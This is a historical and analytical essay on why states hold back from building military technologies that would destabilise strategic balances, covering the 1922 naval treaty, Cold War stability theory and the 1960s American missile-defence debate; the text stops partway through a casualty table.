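# Why states refrain from developing military technologies that would destabilise strategic balances

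## What makes a weapon destabilising, and what counts as restraint

In the study of armaments, restraint means not developing, testing or deploying a weapon that a state could plausibly build. Strategists are particularly interested in cases where a state held back at least in part because the weapon would have upset its military balance with a rival. The best-documented case is missile defence. In the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to leave nearly all of their territory undefended against each other's long-range missiles. The limits lasted until the United States left the treaty in 2002.

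This bargain seems odd, because most people would expect a government to shield its citizens from nuclear attack if it could. It seems just as odd to give up a missile accurate enough to destroy enemy missiles in their silos, since it might win a war or at least let its owner survive one. Cold War strategists answered that a weapon which protects its owner can also leave the owner worse off, by making war more likely or setting off an arms race. That argument may not explain what governments actually did.

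### Balance, vulnerability and stability

The strategic balance between two rivals is the relation between their forces that determines whether either could defeat or disarm the other without unbearable losses. Between nuclear powers, it depends largely on which forces would survive a first strike, an opening nuclear attack. Strategists call an attack on the enemy's nuclear forces, rather than its cities, counterforce. A state that can absorb such an attack and still retaliate with devastating force has a second-strike capability. *Deterring or Spiralling?* (Ellison, Sweijs and Ghirotto, 2025) lists five ways to secure one: build more weapons than an enemy can destroy at once, hide them, keep them moving, harden their silos, or delegate the authority to launch. It adds that none of these makes a force invulnerable. When both rivals have this capability, each can devastate the other whoever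 strikes first, a condition known as mutual vulnerability.

Political leaders seldom like being vulnerable to nuclear attack, and many prefer damage limitation, which means reducing the harm an enemy's nuclear weapons can do. They can try to destroy the weapons before launch, intercept them in flight, or, as Ellison and colleagues point out, disrupt the enemy's ability to give the order. The most advanced military powers increasingly pursue all three together, which is why even a purely defensive system can alarm a rival. The system would work best against a retaliation already weakened by a first strike, so the rival has to consider whether it is meant to support one. This is a case of the security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to protect itself make another less secure, even if neither wants war.

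Strategic stability combines crisis stability, in which no side gains by striking first in a crisis, with arms-race stability, in which no side gains by racing to build more arms. James Acton, a nuclear policy analyst writing in Colby and Gerson's *Strategic Stability* (2013), defines both strictly. A crisis is stable if neither side has, or believes it has, an incentive to use nuclear weapons first out of fear that the other is about to do so. Arms-race stability is the absence of incentives to enlarge or improve a nuclear force out of fear that an opponent would gain a meaningful advantage by striking first in a crisis. Both definitions require fear of the other side's first strike, so firing nuclear weapons to stave off defeat by tanks and aircraft would not count as crisis instability.

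### A worked example

Suppose a state has 200 warheads, and its rival has a defence that stops 75% of incoming warheads. If the state launches all 200, 50 arrive. If the rival strikes first and destroys 80% of the warheads on the ground, the state can launch only the remaining 40, and 10 arrive. In general, if *N* is the number of warheads, *s* the share that survives a first strike and *d* the share that the defence stops, the number arriving is *N* × *s* × (1 − *d*).

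| Warheads arriving | No defence | Defence that stops 75% |
|---|---|---|
| State launches all 200 | 200 | 50 |
| State launches the 40 that survive a first strike | 40 | 10 |

It is often said that an imperfect defence helps most the side that strikes first. This claim depends on the fact that damage does not rise in proportion to the number of warheads that arrive. Counting warheads alone would not support it, because a first strike cuts the number arriving to a fifth with or without the defence (from 50 to 10, or from 200 to 40), and the defence stops more warheads from the full salvo (150) than from the depleted one (30). But a leader has little to choose between 200 warheads and 40, since either number would wreck the country. There may be a real choice between 50 and 10. Ten nuclear explosions would be a catastrophe without precedent, yet a leader convinced that war was coming anyway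 might think the country could survive ten and not fifty.

The effect is stronger if the defence has a fixed stock of interceptors. If it has 150 and each reliably stops one warhead, 50 warheads from the full salvo still get through, but none of the 40 that survive a first strike do. An actual system would do worse, because real interceptors miss and defenders may fire several at one target.

The state with 200 warheads can land 50 on target if it launches early but only 10 if it waits to be hit, so in a crisis it has a reason not to wait. The rival can make the same calculation, so it has a reason to hurry too. In calmer times, the state will want to restore its ability to retaliate. Only one warhead in twenty gets past both the first strike and the defence (0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05), so to land 50 after being hit, the state would need 1,000 warheads, five times what it has. The rival would then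 want a larger defence. Strategists use the term action–reaction for this pattern, in which one side's weapons programme causes the other to build in response.

Instead of building more warheads, the state could move its forces to submarines and mobile launchers. If 80% of them then survived a first strike, it could launch 160 and land 40. Kent, DeValk and Thaler (1988), analysts at the American research organisation RAND, found something similar in the real arsenals of the 1980s. In *A Calculus of First-Strike Stability*, they concluded that the types of weapon and the way each side based them mattered more than total numbers, and that reductions alone might even make a first strike more tempting.

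The same device can be stabilising in one place and destabilising in another. Interceptors around missile silos protect a state's ability to retaliate, while interceptors around its cities weaken the retaliation it would suffer. Scale also matters: Kent and Thaler (1990) judged in *First-Strike Stability and Strategic Defenses* that both superpowers could defend against an accidental launch or a third country's attack without undermining stability between them, though the first phase of the American system then planned seemed to exceed that level.

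For offensive weapons, the comparable worry is how much an attacker can destroy with each weapon it uses. A missile with multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs) carries several warheads, each aimed at its own target. The Russian scholar Alexei Arbatov explains in *Nuclear Deterrence* (2019) that one such missile could hit several enemy missiles at their bases and so eliminate far more warheads than it carried. Arbatov also reports models of a Russian–American exchange in which the attacker could destroy no more than half of the other side's forces and would use up 20% more weapons than it hit. The balance in those models is stable by this measure, because an attack would deplete the attacker's arsenal more than its opponent's.

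### A term without an agreed meaning

Officials and scholars have never agreed on a definition of strategic stability. Acton, drawing on the American arms-control official Edward Warner, distinguishes a narrow use (no incentive to strike first or to build up forces), a wider one (no armed conflict between nuclear-armed states) and a very wide one (peaceful and harmonious relations across a region or the world). Early on, there was also disagreement about whether mutual vulnerability was stable. In 1955 a panel under James Killian, a science adviser to President Eisenhower, foresaw a time when each superpower could destroy the other regardless of who struck first. It called this a period of "instability" and urged the United States to delay it as long as possible, as Michael Gerson recounts in Colby and Gerson. Later strategists saw the same condition as the defining feature of stability.

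Washington and Moscow once agreed in writing on what strategic stability required. In the *Soviet-United States Joint Statement on Future Negotiations on Nuclear and Space Arms* (1990), they undertook to remove incentives for a nuclear first strike, reduce the number of warheads concentrated on each missile, favour forces that could survive attack, and seek "an appropriate relationship between strategic offenses and defenses". According to Arbatov, they never formally invoked the concept again.

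The phrase has since spread well beyond that meaning. In May 2026 Donald Trump and Xi Jinping endorsed a "constructive relationship of strategic stability". The *Briefing by Foreign Minister Wang Yi on China-U.S. Summit and Common Understandings* (2026) explained this as cooperation, competition within proper limits, and respect for each side's core interests, without mentioning warheads. Liu's *China and the U.S. Agreed to 'Strategic Stability' in Beijing* observes that in Washington the phrase often implies reducing risk between rivals, which is much less than Beijing wants from it. Yet within days China used the phrase in or close to its 1990 meaning, when it joined Russia in condemning an American missile-defence plan as a threat to strategic stability. Their objection, quoted in The Standard's *Russia and China scold the United States over Golden Dome plans*, was that the plan ignored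 the link between offensive and defensive weapons.

Some critics would drop the whole framework. The National Institute for Public Policy (2021), an American think tank, argues that sorting weapons into stabilising and destabilising offers little guidance today, particularly given its reading of Russian views on using nuclear weapons first. Peters (2026), in *Strategic Stability in a Three-Nuclear-Peer World*, objects that any two of three equal nuclear powers could combine against the third and gain the advantage in a first strike, so mutual vulnerability no longer describes the situation. The historian Francis Gavin, in *Strategic Stability and Its Limits* (2026), finds little evidence that accidents, surprise attacks or arms races have been the main causes of modern wars, which he thinks grew out of political conflict.

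Acton partly answers objections like Gavin's. The economist Thomas Schelling, who set out the theory of crisis stability in 1960, never held that weapons were the main cause of war, only that fear of being struck first could turn an already dangerous crisis into war. This seems right, though it leaves open how often such crises occur. Leaders can also act on a theory whether or not it is true. The narrow meaning of "destabilising" is the useful one for asking why they gave up particular weapons, because the widest meaning covers almost any unfriendly act.

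### What counts as restraint

A state can hold back from researching, testing or deploying a weapon. Other governments can most easily confirm that a weapon has not been deployed, because satellites can photograph a missile field or a large radar, whereas laboratory work may look much the same whatever its purpose. But a state that stops just before deployment still has a tested design, and may be able to field the weapon fairly quickly if relations worsen. States can also halt an earlier stage of development after reaching a later one. By 2010, the recognised nuclear powers had adopted a voluntary moratorium on nuclear test explosions while keeping the weapons they had already deployed.

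Restraint also differs in what a state expects in return. A state acting unilaterally holds back without requiring anything of its rival, although it may hope for a response. Ellison and colleagues, for example, suggest that European governments limit the use of AI in military decisions about force as a signal to China. Under a tacit understanding, each side refrains, without a signed agreement, for as long as it sees the other doing so. In a negotiated agreement, the parties write down what the limit covers, how they will check it and how a party may leave. The exchange can be explicit, as in a 1950s American disarmament study, quoted by Gerson, that advised giving up the chance of a surprise attack on the Soviet Union "in exchange for substantial assurance against a surprise attack". Many stabilising measures involve no restraint, as when a state builds more weapons, such as submarines,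 to protect its retaliatory force.

A state's lack of a weapon is weak evidence of restraint. Most countries, for example, have no defence against intercontinental missiles because they could not build one. Calling it restraint requires some sign that the state could have built the weapon, such as a working prototype or a rival of similar skill that built it, and that somebody there wanted it. Government papers in which the armed forces ask for a weapon and the leadership refuses are very good evidence. A state's behaviour after a limit ends is also very good evidence, but has to be read with more caution. A state that starts building at once was probably holding back, unless a new threat had changed its mind in the meantime.

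New START, the treaty that capped American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* raises the possibility that the United States, Russia and China might voluntarily observe the treaty's limit of 700 deployed missiles and bombers. China might well accept, because, as the arms-control scholar Jeffrey Lewis notes there, it is unlikely to exceed 700 even if it loads every launcher it has. Such a promise could have diplomatic value, but it would be weak evidence of restraint because China would be giving up almost nothing.

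### Five explanations

Where a state really did hold back, its reasons are still open to argument. Five explanations compete, and they predict different things.

- Concern for stability: leaders refrain because they believe the weapon would push a rival to strike early or to build more. If so, they should worry most about weapons that work, and should be wary of their own counterforce weapons as well as of missile defence.
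- Pursuit of advantage: a state accepts a limit because it constrains the rival more, or frees money for a field in which the state is ahead. One would then expect it to press on wherever the limit does not apply. Gavin points out that after 1972 the United States spent enormous sums on weapons suited to attacking Soviet nuclear forces.
- Cost and technical failure: the weapon does not work, or the enemy can defeat it too cheaply. Analysts express the second problem as a cost-exchange ratio, what the defender must spend to cancel one extra unit of the attacker's spending. At three dollars to one, a defender with an equal budget loses the race even if every interceptor hits.
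- Domestic politics: legislators, armed services, arms manufacturers or voters block a programme, or keep one alive that strategists would gladly drop.
- The ability to check compliance: a state may want a limit and still refuse it because it could not detect cheating. Negotiators rely on national technical means, the satellites and other intelligence that a state can use without entering the other's territory, and sometimes on inspectors. This explains which weapons states manage to limit better than it explains why they wish to.

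Several of these explanations can be true of one decision. A state loses little by giving up a defence that performs badly, so a leader who fears instability and one who only wants to save money may sign the same treaty, and both will probably talk about stability in public. The informative cases are those in which the explanations imply different decisions, such as when a government declines to build an affordable weapon that works, or builds one that may not work.

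## From naval limits to a theory of arms control, 1921–1966

In 1921 President Warren Harding's government invited the other leading naval powers to Washington to head off a race in capital ships, the battleships and battlecruisers that were then the main measure of a navy. The treaty that five of them signed in February 1922 obliged the United States, the British Empire and Japan to scrap ships they had already built or begun. With a few named exceptions, none of the five could start a new capital ship for ten years. The official text, the UK Foreign Office's *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament* (1924), limited each new ship to 35,000 tons and 16-inch guns, and set these totals:

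| | Capital ships (tons) | Aircraft carriers (tons) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| British Empire | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 81,000 |
| France | 175,000 | 60,000 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 60,000 |

The treaty also froze fortifications and naval bases across much of the Pacific. It barred the United States from strengthening its bases in the Philippines and Guam, Britain from strengthening those in Hong Kong, and Japan from strengthening those on Formosa and several smaller island groups. Hawaii and Singapore were exempt, Singapore because it lies west of the line where the British freeze began.

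The freeze on bases mattered because Japan was limited to three-fifths of the American tonnage. At that ratio, it could not expect to win a battle near Hawaii, but it could hope to win one near home, against a fleet that had crossed an ocean and had no strong base nearby for repairs. If the United States had been free to build such a base in the Philippines, the ratio would have looked much more threatening to Japan. Maurer (2018), in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, accordingly treats the two limits as a single attempt to make the Pacific favour the defender.

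Besides stability, the five governments said in the preamble that they wanted to reduce the burden of competition. American politics also favoured limits. The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later* describes how Senator William Borah led opposition in Congress to continuing the wartime naval build-up. Harding, according to a US Navy history, saw a political advantage in championing arms limitation. So some of the ships the United States bargained with may have been ones that Congress would not have funded.

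Each side also expected to do well against its rival. Maurer counts the ratio that the United States and Britain imposed on Japan as an advantage for them. The National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22* recounts that Katō Tomosaburō, the navy minister who led Japan's delegation, saw a gain for Japan too, because the Americans would have to cut a fleet that threatened Japanese interests. Both views make sense if Japan would have fallen further behind in an unlimited race.

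### Why ships and not armies or aircraft

The same governments discussed limits on armies and air forces and agreed on none. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, trace the difference to what each state could find out for itself about the others' arms. A capital ship took years to build, usually in the open. The British Admiralty expected in 1921 that it would soon hear of any new battleship or submarine, and the French agreed that nobody could lay a keel without the world knowing. Spies might miss a small excess in tonnage but would notice a large one. The treaty therefore needed no inspectors, and the parties only promised to tell each other the dates and dimensions of replacement ships.

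Soldiers and aircraft were harder to count usefully, because conscription let a state enlarge its army quickly and a factory that made civilian aircraft could switch to bombers. Inspectors could have helped. Allied officials had supervised Germany's disarmament after 1919, and both Britain and France thought the system had worked. France wanted inspection in any agreement on land or air forces, but Britain refused.

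In 1932 the Admiralty warned that inspectors might discover how far Britain's stocks of war material had fallen. It could accept the risk of low stocks only while other countries did not know about them. The First Lord of the Admiralty called this the "bareness of the cupboard". If the French saw it, they would have reason to doubt Britain's promise in the 1925 Locarno treaty to defend them against Germany. American officials likewise worried about what Japan might learn of the defences in the Philippines. Coe and Vaynman, who build a general theory of arms control on such cases, call this the transparency–security trade-off, in which monitoring that proves compliance may also reveal information useful for attack.

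Their explanation fits the failure to limit armies and aircraft well, but it fits the gaps in the naval treaty less well. The Admiralty expected to hear of a new submarine as readily as a new battleship, yet the parties in 1922 set no total for submarines or for cruisers of up to 10,000 tons. Evidently they did not want some limits even though they could have checked them.

### How the naval limits ended

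The *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament* (text at NavWeaps), agreed at London in 1930, extended the pause in building capital ships to the end of 1936. But in December 1934 Japan, no longer willing to accept a lower ratio, gave the two years' notice that ended the Washington treaty. A further agreement in 1936 lowered the maximum gun calibre to 14 inches, with a clause restoring the 16-inch limit if any of the Washington powers stayed out, as Japan did.

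Maurer notes that Germany and Japan had also cheated on their naval commitments. But the system broke down because Japan left openly, not because of cheating. Spies could see a battleship on the slipway as easily in 1934 as in 1922, but the Japanese government's aims had changed, and no monitoring arrangement could have corrected that.

The treaty also steered competition towards weapons that later mattered more. It allowed each party to convert two capital ships due for scrapping into aircraft carriers. Japan converted *Akagi* and *Kaga* under this provision, and both were among the six carriers that attacked Pearl Harbor in 1941.

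### Vulnerable bombers

By the late 1950s many Western commentators believed that nuclear weapons had made a general war too destructive for anyone to start. Albert Wohlstetter, an analyst at RAND, thought this complacent and argued in *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1958) that only a second-strike capability could deter an attack. The journalist Richard Rovere had written that aggression would be folly for the Russians even if they had 10,000 missiles and the United States had only ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers. Wohlstetter replied that even if the ten bombers stood at separate bases in extremely strong shelters, the chance of one surviving would be about one in a million. With 1,000 missiles aimed at each bomber, each missile would need only a 1.4% chance of destroying its target to produce such odds (0.986 multiplied by itself 1,000 times is less than one in a million).

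A retaliatory force had to operate safely and affordably in peacetime, survive the attack, receive an order to retaliate, reach enemy territory, get through the defences, and destroy its targets despite shelters. For American bombers, the obvious problem was surviving the attack. A squadron and its supporting aircraft might cost half a billion dollars over five years, and a missile costing about $16 million could destroy it on the ground. Even after allowing for missiles that failed or missed, Wohlstetter put the cost ratio at around ten to one in the attacker's favour. Bases in Europe and Asia were more vulnerable, because the Soviet Union could deliver 50 to 100 times as much explosive yield there as at intercontinental range.

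Wohlstetter compared two powers that could each disarm the other to gunfighters in a Western, whose only reasonable hope of surviving is to shoot first. By this logic, American missiles stationed close to the Soviet Union could provoke the war they were supposed to prevent, because they would be very good at striking first but might be too exposed to survive an attack and retaliate. Protected forces made war less likely because they gave an enemy a strong reason not to attack and allowed their owner to wait while it checked whether a warning was a false alarm.

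His main remedy was to spend more on protection, with agreements as a possible complement. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, from February 1959, concluded that deterrent strength must be "overwhelming". The idea that vulnerable weapons are dangerous can evidently justify a build-up as easily as restraint.

### The conference on surprise attack

From 10 November to 18 December 1958, experts from five NATO and five Warsaw Pact countries met in Geneva to look for practical ways to prevent a surprise attack. American officials had some reason for hope, because a CIA paper, *Probable Soviet Positions at a Technical Conference* (1958), predicted that Moscow would seek greater security partly by making nuclear war less likely.

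The two sides could not agree on an agenda. In Moscow radio broadcasts collected by the CIA (1958), the Soviet side linked the subject to abolishing foreign bases and reducing conventional forces, while the American delegate kept to technical questions. They also disagreed about inspection. According to the N.Z. Press Association's *Conference at Geneva*, the Soviet diplomat Vassily Kuznetsov complained that the West wanted control posts on Soviet soil to gather military information, and had turned the conference into "a means of preparing a surprise attack". This was propaganda, but the worry closely resembled Britain's in 1932, since an inspector who can confirm that bombers are not preparing to take off also learns where they are.

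Moscow proposed resuming the conference on 15 January, in a note circulated by the Soviet ambassador to the United Nations (Sobolev, 1959, *Question of Measures to Prevent Surprise Attack*), but it never reconvened. According to the US State Department's *Summary of Print Volume III*, President Eisenhower's science adviser, George Kistiakowsky, concluded that inspection would not have been enough anyway, because nobody could monitor submarines carrying missiles. Kistiakowsky preferred actual nuclear disarmament. Thomas Schelling instead asked which weapons each side should want the other to keep.

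### Restraint between enemies

Schelling set out his theory of arms control in a 1960 article, reprinted as *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization* (2005), and developed it with Morton Halperin in *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961). They used "arms control" to mean any military cooperation between potential enemies that makes war less likely, less destructive or less costly to prepare for, with disarmament as only one possible means.

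The argument starts from the fact that enemies can both lose from a war. The United States and the Soviet Union each wanted to avoid a war set off by a false alarm, a third country, or the belief that the other was about to attack. They could share these interests without trusting each other. Schelling thought that pretending to trust might hinder cooperation, and pointed out that ancient despots had exchanged hostages while still hating one another.

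Schelling considered military technology "a main determinant of the likelihood of war", because recent weapons had increased the advantage of going first and shortened the time for deciding. This could matter even to a government that wants peace. Suppose that it would lose nothing if peace held, 100 units if its rival started a war, and 90 if it started the war itself. If *p* is the probability that the rival is about to attack, waiting means an average loss of 100*p* and striking means a certain loss of 90. The government does better to wait unless it is more than 90% sure that an attack is coming. Now suppose that it has weapons able to destroy most of the rival's forces on the ground, so that it would lose only 20 by starting the war. It then does better to strike if it thinks the chance of an attack is just over 20%. The rival may know this and have its own reasons to attack quickly.

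A state may gain by giving up a weapon suited to a first strike, particularly if its rival does the same. Each loses a chance to win but is less likely to be attacked out of fear. The MIT political scientist Pool (1961) summed up the writing of the time in *On Escalation and Deterrence*, calling poorly protected first-strike weapons "the villains of the piece".

This reasoning contradicted some older ideas about disarmament. Diplomats at the League of Nations' disarmament conference in the 1930s had prioritised limiting offensive arms, and most campaigners had wanted fewer arms of every kind. In Schelling's view, a missile that could hit only cities was safer than one accurate enough to hit other missiles. Arms control might even cost more than an arms race if it meant replacing cheap, exposed weapons with expensive, protected ones.

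None of this required a treaty. When Schelling wrote, the United States and the Soviet Union had both stopped nuclear tests for some time without signing anything, and each would probably have resumed if the other did. He saw similar understandings in the routes of patrolling bombers and in the absence of jamming against military communications. Such limits had to be simple, because two governments could both recognise a halt to all tests but were unlikely to settle independently on the same maximum yield. Each government also had to make its motive clear, because a rival that mistook a safer force for a preparation to attack would not reciprocate. These understandings could be fragile, however, as when the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961.

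They are also easy to imagine where they do not exist. Schelling suggested that the American government disliked civil defence partly because shelters might open a new dimension of the arms race. The US State Department's summary of the internal debate records different objections. Eisenhower doubted that shelters were worth billions of dollars and feared they would push Europe towards neutrality, while Secretary of State John Foster Dulles worried about the psychology of the American people. Cost and politics seem to explain the restraint in this case without reference to stability.

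Schelling saw other difficulties. Experts would disagree about which weapons were stabilising, and they might change their minds. They might see a satellite as a reassuring source of warning one year and as an aid to targeting the next. A narrow limit could also favour one side so much that the other would refuse it, whereas the biases in a larger package might cancel out.

Hedley Bull's *The Control of the Arms Race*, also published in 1961, defined arms control as international restraint in armaments policy, whether in the number, type, deployment or use of weapons. Maurer groups Bull with Schelling and Halperin as theorists who thought negotiation could build a stable balance of terror. Incoming officials of the Kennedy administration received copies of Schelling and Halperin's book within weeks of the inauguration.

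### Gavin's case against the theory

In the same year, Schelling was advising Kennedy on how to use the risk of nuclear war. *Strategic Stability and Its Limits* emphasises his memorandum on the crisis over West Berlin, which the president read in July 1961. The city lay deep inside East Germany, where Soviet and allied forces could easily overwhelm a Western relief column. Schelling advised that any use of nuclear weapons there should aim to raise the risk facing Soviet leaders, and that destroying the target would be incidental. Paul Nitze, a senior Pentagon official under Kennedy, later criticised this advice because if one side used three weapons, the other might use six and the first would answer with twelve, until somebody decided that an all-out first strike was the sensible move. Gavin also traces the graduated American bombing of North Vietnam to Schelling's ideas about coercion,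 which his protégé John McNaughton brought into the Johnson administration.

Gavin sees a contradiction here, because arms control was supposed to reduce the risks that coercion exploited. Schelling's writing suggests a reply. In the 1980 preface to *The Strategy of Conflict*, he treated conflict and common interest as "aspects of an integral structure". The contents of his *Arms and Influence* (1966) include both "The Manipulation of Risk" and "The Dynamics of Mutual Alarm". One theory can cover both subjects because a threat to let events get out of hand works only if both sides want to avoid war.

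That makes the theory consistent, but it does not make the Berlin advice safe. In the calculation above, protecting both sides' forces raises the level of suspicion at which a government would strike, but a nuclear explosion meant as a signal could raise its suspicion past any such level. Leaders might also take more risks because they believed the balance was stable. Strategists call this the stability–instability paradox, in which both sides may feel freer to start smaller conflicts if neither can win a nuclear war.

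Gavin objects that Schelling and his colleagues drew lessons from wars they had misunderstood. The place and timing of the attack on Pearl Harbor surprised Americans, but war with Japan did not, since it followed months of demands that both governments knew might lead to it. Strategists thought that in the crisis of July 1914, mobilisation plans dragged governments into a war nobody wanted, but most historians now attribute the war to deliberate political choices. The most intense arms race of the mid-nineteenth century, between the British and French navies, did not end in war.

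These corrections weaken the examples more than Wohlstetter's argument, which rested on the range, yield and accuracy of weapons that did not exist in 1914 or 1941. But the historical record is a reason not to be very confident that technology is "a main determinant" of war.

Gavin also asks whether stability needed so much effort. If a few surviving bombs are enough to deter, stability should come almost automatically and arms control adds little. The best reply is Wohlstetter's argument that a few bombs deter only if they are likely to survive an attack.

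The hardest objection for defenders to answer is that stability between the superpowers could encourage the spread of nuclear weapons to their allies. The United States had promised to defend West Germany against larger conventional forces, if necessary by using nuclear weapons first. Once an American president could expect devastating retaliation, the promise became less believable, and West Germany had more reason to want a bomb of its own. Gavin adds that the superpowers reached an understanding over Germany in 1963, while the United States still had overwhelming nuclear superiority, so they had not needed a stable balance to reach it.

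Schelling had conceded that stable deterrence was "a poor second best" to a peaceful disarmed world, but this did not help with the problem of allies. Wohlstetter, more practically, proposed building up conventional forces so that the West would not have to threaten nuclear war over every limited attack. Eisenhower resisted large increases because of the cost, which left the defence of West Germany heavily dependent on a threat to use nuclear weapons first. That threat would become harder to believe as the balance grew more stable.

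## The argument over missile defence, 1962–1969

In the mid-1950s the US Army began work on Nike-Zeus, a system for shooting down long-range missiles, and in 1959 it proposed building 120 batteries for $13–14 billion. President Eisenhower agreed to fund only tests. By late 1966 the Army had a much better design, Nike-X, and the pressure to build it was strong. The Soviet Union was installing a defence around Moscow, Congress had voted about $168 million to prepare for production, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, wanted to deploy it.

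Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara advised President Lyndon Johnson against using the NIKE-X missile defence system to defend cities against the Soviet Union. His draft memorandum of 2 December, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Production and Deployment of the NIKE-X* (1966), explains how the system would work and why he opposed this use.

### How the systems worked

Nike-Zeus's radars turned mechanically, so each could follow only a few objects at a time. Its interceptor was slow and had to launch while the target was still in space, where light decoys travel just as heavy warheads do. Nike-X had phased-array radars, which steer their beams electronically and could track many more objects at once. It also had two kinds of interceptor, both carrying nuclear warheads.

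Spartan, the high layer, was meant to reach targets more than 400 nautical miles away and up to 280 nautical miles high. Since there is no air at that height to carry a blast, its warhead would use X-rays to destroy ordinary warheads 10 to 100 miles away and hardened ones 5 to 10 miles away. About a dozen batteries could give the whole country some cover. Sprint, the low layer, could climb to 80,000 feet in ten seconds, so the defenders could wait until the atmosphere had separated light decoys from warheads. But a Sprint battery protected only the area within about 25 miles.

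The Soviet interceptor, Galosh, resembled Spartan but depended on mechanically steered radars, which the Americans had given up. American intelligence counted six complexes under construction around Moscow, with 96 launchers in total. Analysts disagreed about a second network, known as Tallinn, which may have been built only to shoot down aircraft.

| System | Status | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
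| Nike-X | In development from the early 1960s | Defend 25 or 50 cities against Soviet attack, with thinner cover for the whole country |
| Moscow system | Under construction by 1966 | Defend the Moscow area |
| Sentinel | Announced September 1967 | Defend the country against a small Chinese attack |
| Safeguard | Announced March 1969 | Defend American missile silos, and the country against small or accidental attacks |

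### How an attacker could respond

Decoys were the cheapest countermeasure. In space, a metal-coated balloon can look like a warhead to a radar, so Spartan interceptors might be fired at balloons. Sprint interceptors could engage warheads lower down, in the atmosphere, where decoys could be told apart from them, but a defence that relied on Sprint left most of the country uncovered. An attacker could explode warheads on the ground outside the protected areas and let the wind carry fallout over the cities.

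Radar blackout was less well understood. A nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere leaves a region that radar cannot penetrate, which is larger at greater heights and for lower radar frequencies. This was a serious problem for Spartan, which needed low-frequency radars to find its targets at long range. An attacker could set off a few warheads early to blind the radars, and Spartan's own explosions might do the same. Higher frequencies would have helped but would have made the radars more expensive. McNamara admitted that nobody knew how many Soviet explosions it would take to black out the radars, because neither country had carried out many tests at the relevant heights.

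An attacker could also send more objects than the radars could handle (saturation) or more than the defender had interceptors for (exhaustion). The United States had about 1,566 warheads on ballistic missiles in the 1967 fiscal year. Even if each of the 96 Galosh interceptors on launchers destroyed one, the 97th warhead would get through. The interceptors were also useless without radars, which were large, few and hard to protect, so an attacker might only need to disable those. The lighter version of Nike-X had only six of the long-range radars that Spartan needed. American intelligence likewise concluded that the Tallinn system could defend large areas only if the big early-warning radars survived and could still detect targets.

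The United States also could not test the whole system. Programmers had to anticipate every form an attack might take, and the country could not stage an attack with hundreds of missiles to check their work. Time's *THE ABM* reports that Richard Stubbing of the Budget Bureau examined $40 billion worth of aircraft and missile projects begun since 1955 and found that less than 40% of the effort had produced electronics that performed acceptably.

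The physicists Richard Garwin and Hans Bethe took these objections to the public in *Scientific American* in March 1968. They argued that decoys, clouds of metal wire, jamming and blackout could defeat even a defence against China, because a country able to build intercontinental missiles could also build these simpler devices. The attacker could also choose its tactics after seeing the defence. Garwin and Bethe expected a light system to encourage the false belief that defence was effective and to lead to demands for a heavy system.

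Other experts were more hopeful. The Defense Science Board's *DSB BMD 15 SEP 1966* (1966), a report by the Pentagon's outside scientific advisers, concluded that rapid deployment was feasible and that upgrades could keep the defence effective against China and possibly against the Soviet Union. The old Nike-Zeus had intercepted intercontinental missiles over the Pacific in 10 of 14 attempts. These tests showed that one missile could intercept another, but gave little evidence of how a defence would perform against hundreds of missiles with decoys. The United States could clearly have built some form of missile defence, so its hesitation was a real case of restraint.

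### The price of one more missile

In 1964 the Air Force general Glenn Kent led a Pentagon study of damage limitation. Kent (2008) recalls in *Thinking About America's Defense* that, in the published version, ensuring that 70% of Americans survived would cost the defender $0.80 for every $1 the attacker spent. His team then realised that the official rouble exchange rate had distorted the result. When they priced Soviet missiles like American ones, the defender's cost rose to about $2 for every $1, and probably $6 if 90% were to survive. McNamara saw the revised figures and concluded that the United States would probably lose such a race and should seek a treaty limiting nationwide defences.

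McNamara's 1966 estimates were less one-sided than this suggests. They depended on how many Americans the Soviet Union thought it must be able to kill in retaliation, and assumed that it would respond to Nike-X with mobile missiles:

| American deaths that Soviet leaders think will deter | American defence spending cancelled by each Soviet dollar |
|---|---|
| 22 million | $4.00 |
| 33 million | $2.00 |
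| 44 million | $1.00 |
| 55 million | $0.80 |
| 66 million | $0.60 |

Soviet leaders could restore their threat very cheaply if they were content with 22 million, but they would have to outspend the United States if they insisted on 66 million. McNamara told Johnson that they would aim for something like 80 million. But he warned that Nike-X would probably cost 50–100% more than estimated, and doubling the American cost would raise the last figure to $1.20. He also thought that the Soviet Union could put several warheads on each of its existing large missiles for a fraction of the cost of the defence, although this would work best in a first strike.

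The cost of countering a single added missile helps show where the attacker's advantage came from. In the lighter version of Nike-X, 1,100 Sprints cost $700 million, or about $640,000 each, excluding their nuclear warheads and radars. If the Soviet Union adds one missile with one warhead, and the defence fires two Sprints at each warhead, those two Sprints cost only $1.3 million. But the attacker can choose its target at the last moment, so the defender needs two more Sprints at each of the 25 defended cities, or 50 in all, at a cost of $32 million. If the missile costs $16 million, the figure Wohlstetter used in 1958, the defender spends twice as much as the attacker. If the missile carries six warheads for the same price, the defender needs 300 Sprints and spends about twelve times as much.

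Spartan could reverse this result because it covered many cities, so the defender did not have to guess which one would be attacked. Two Spartans cost about $1.8 million and, if they worked, would cheaply cancel the extra missile. But if the missile carried 20 decoys instead of a warhead, a number Kent later used in a similar calculation, the defender would have to fire 40 Spartans, costing $37 million. This assumes that the radars could not identify the decoys and that the decoys were too far apart for one explosion to destroy several. The economic argument against missile defence therefore depended largely on technical questions about decoys and blackout.

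### The Joint Chiefs' request

Johnson heard both sides at the meeting recorded in *Notes on Meeting with the President in Austin, Texas, December 6, 1966*. General Earle Wheeler, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, said that Nike-X might save 30 to 50 million lives. He said that nobody could predict the Soviet response with confidence, and that any response would use up Soviet resources. He also wanted to preserve the nuclear superiority that, in the Chiefs' view, had helped the United States during the Cuban missile crisis.

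McNamara replied that it was "inconceivable" that the Soviet Union would not respond. His staff had calculated how many Americans would die in a nuclear war in 1976:

| | Soviet Union strikes first | United States strikes first |
|---|---|---|
| No Nike-X | 100 million | 80 million |
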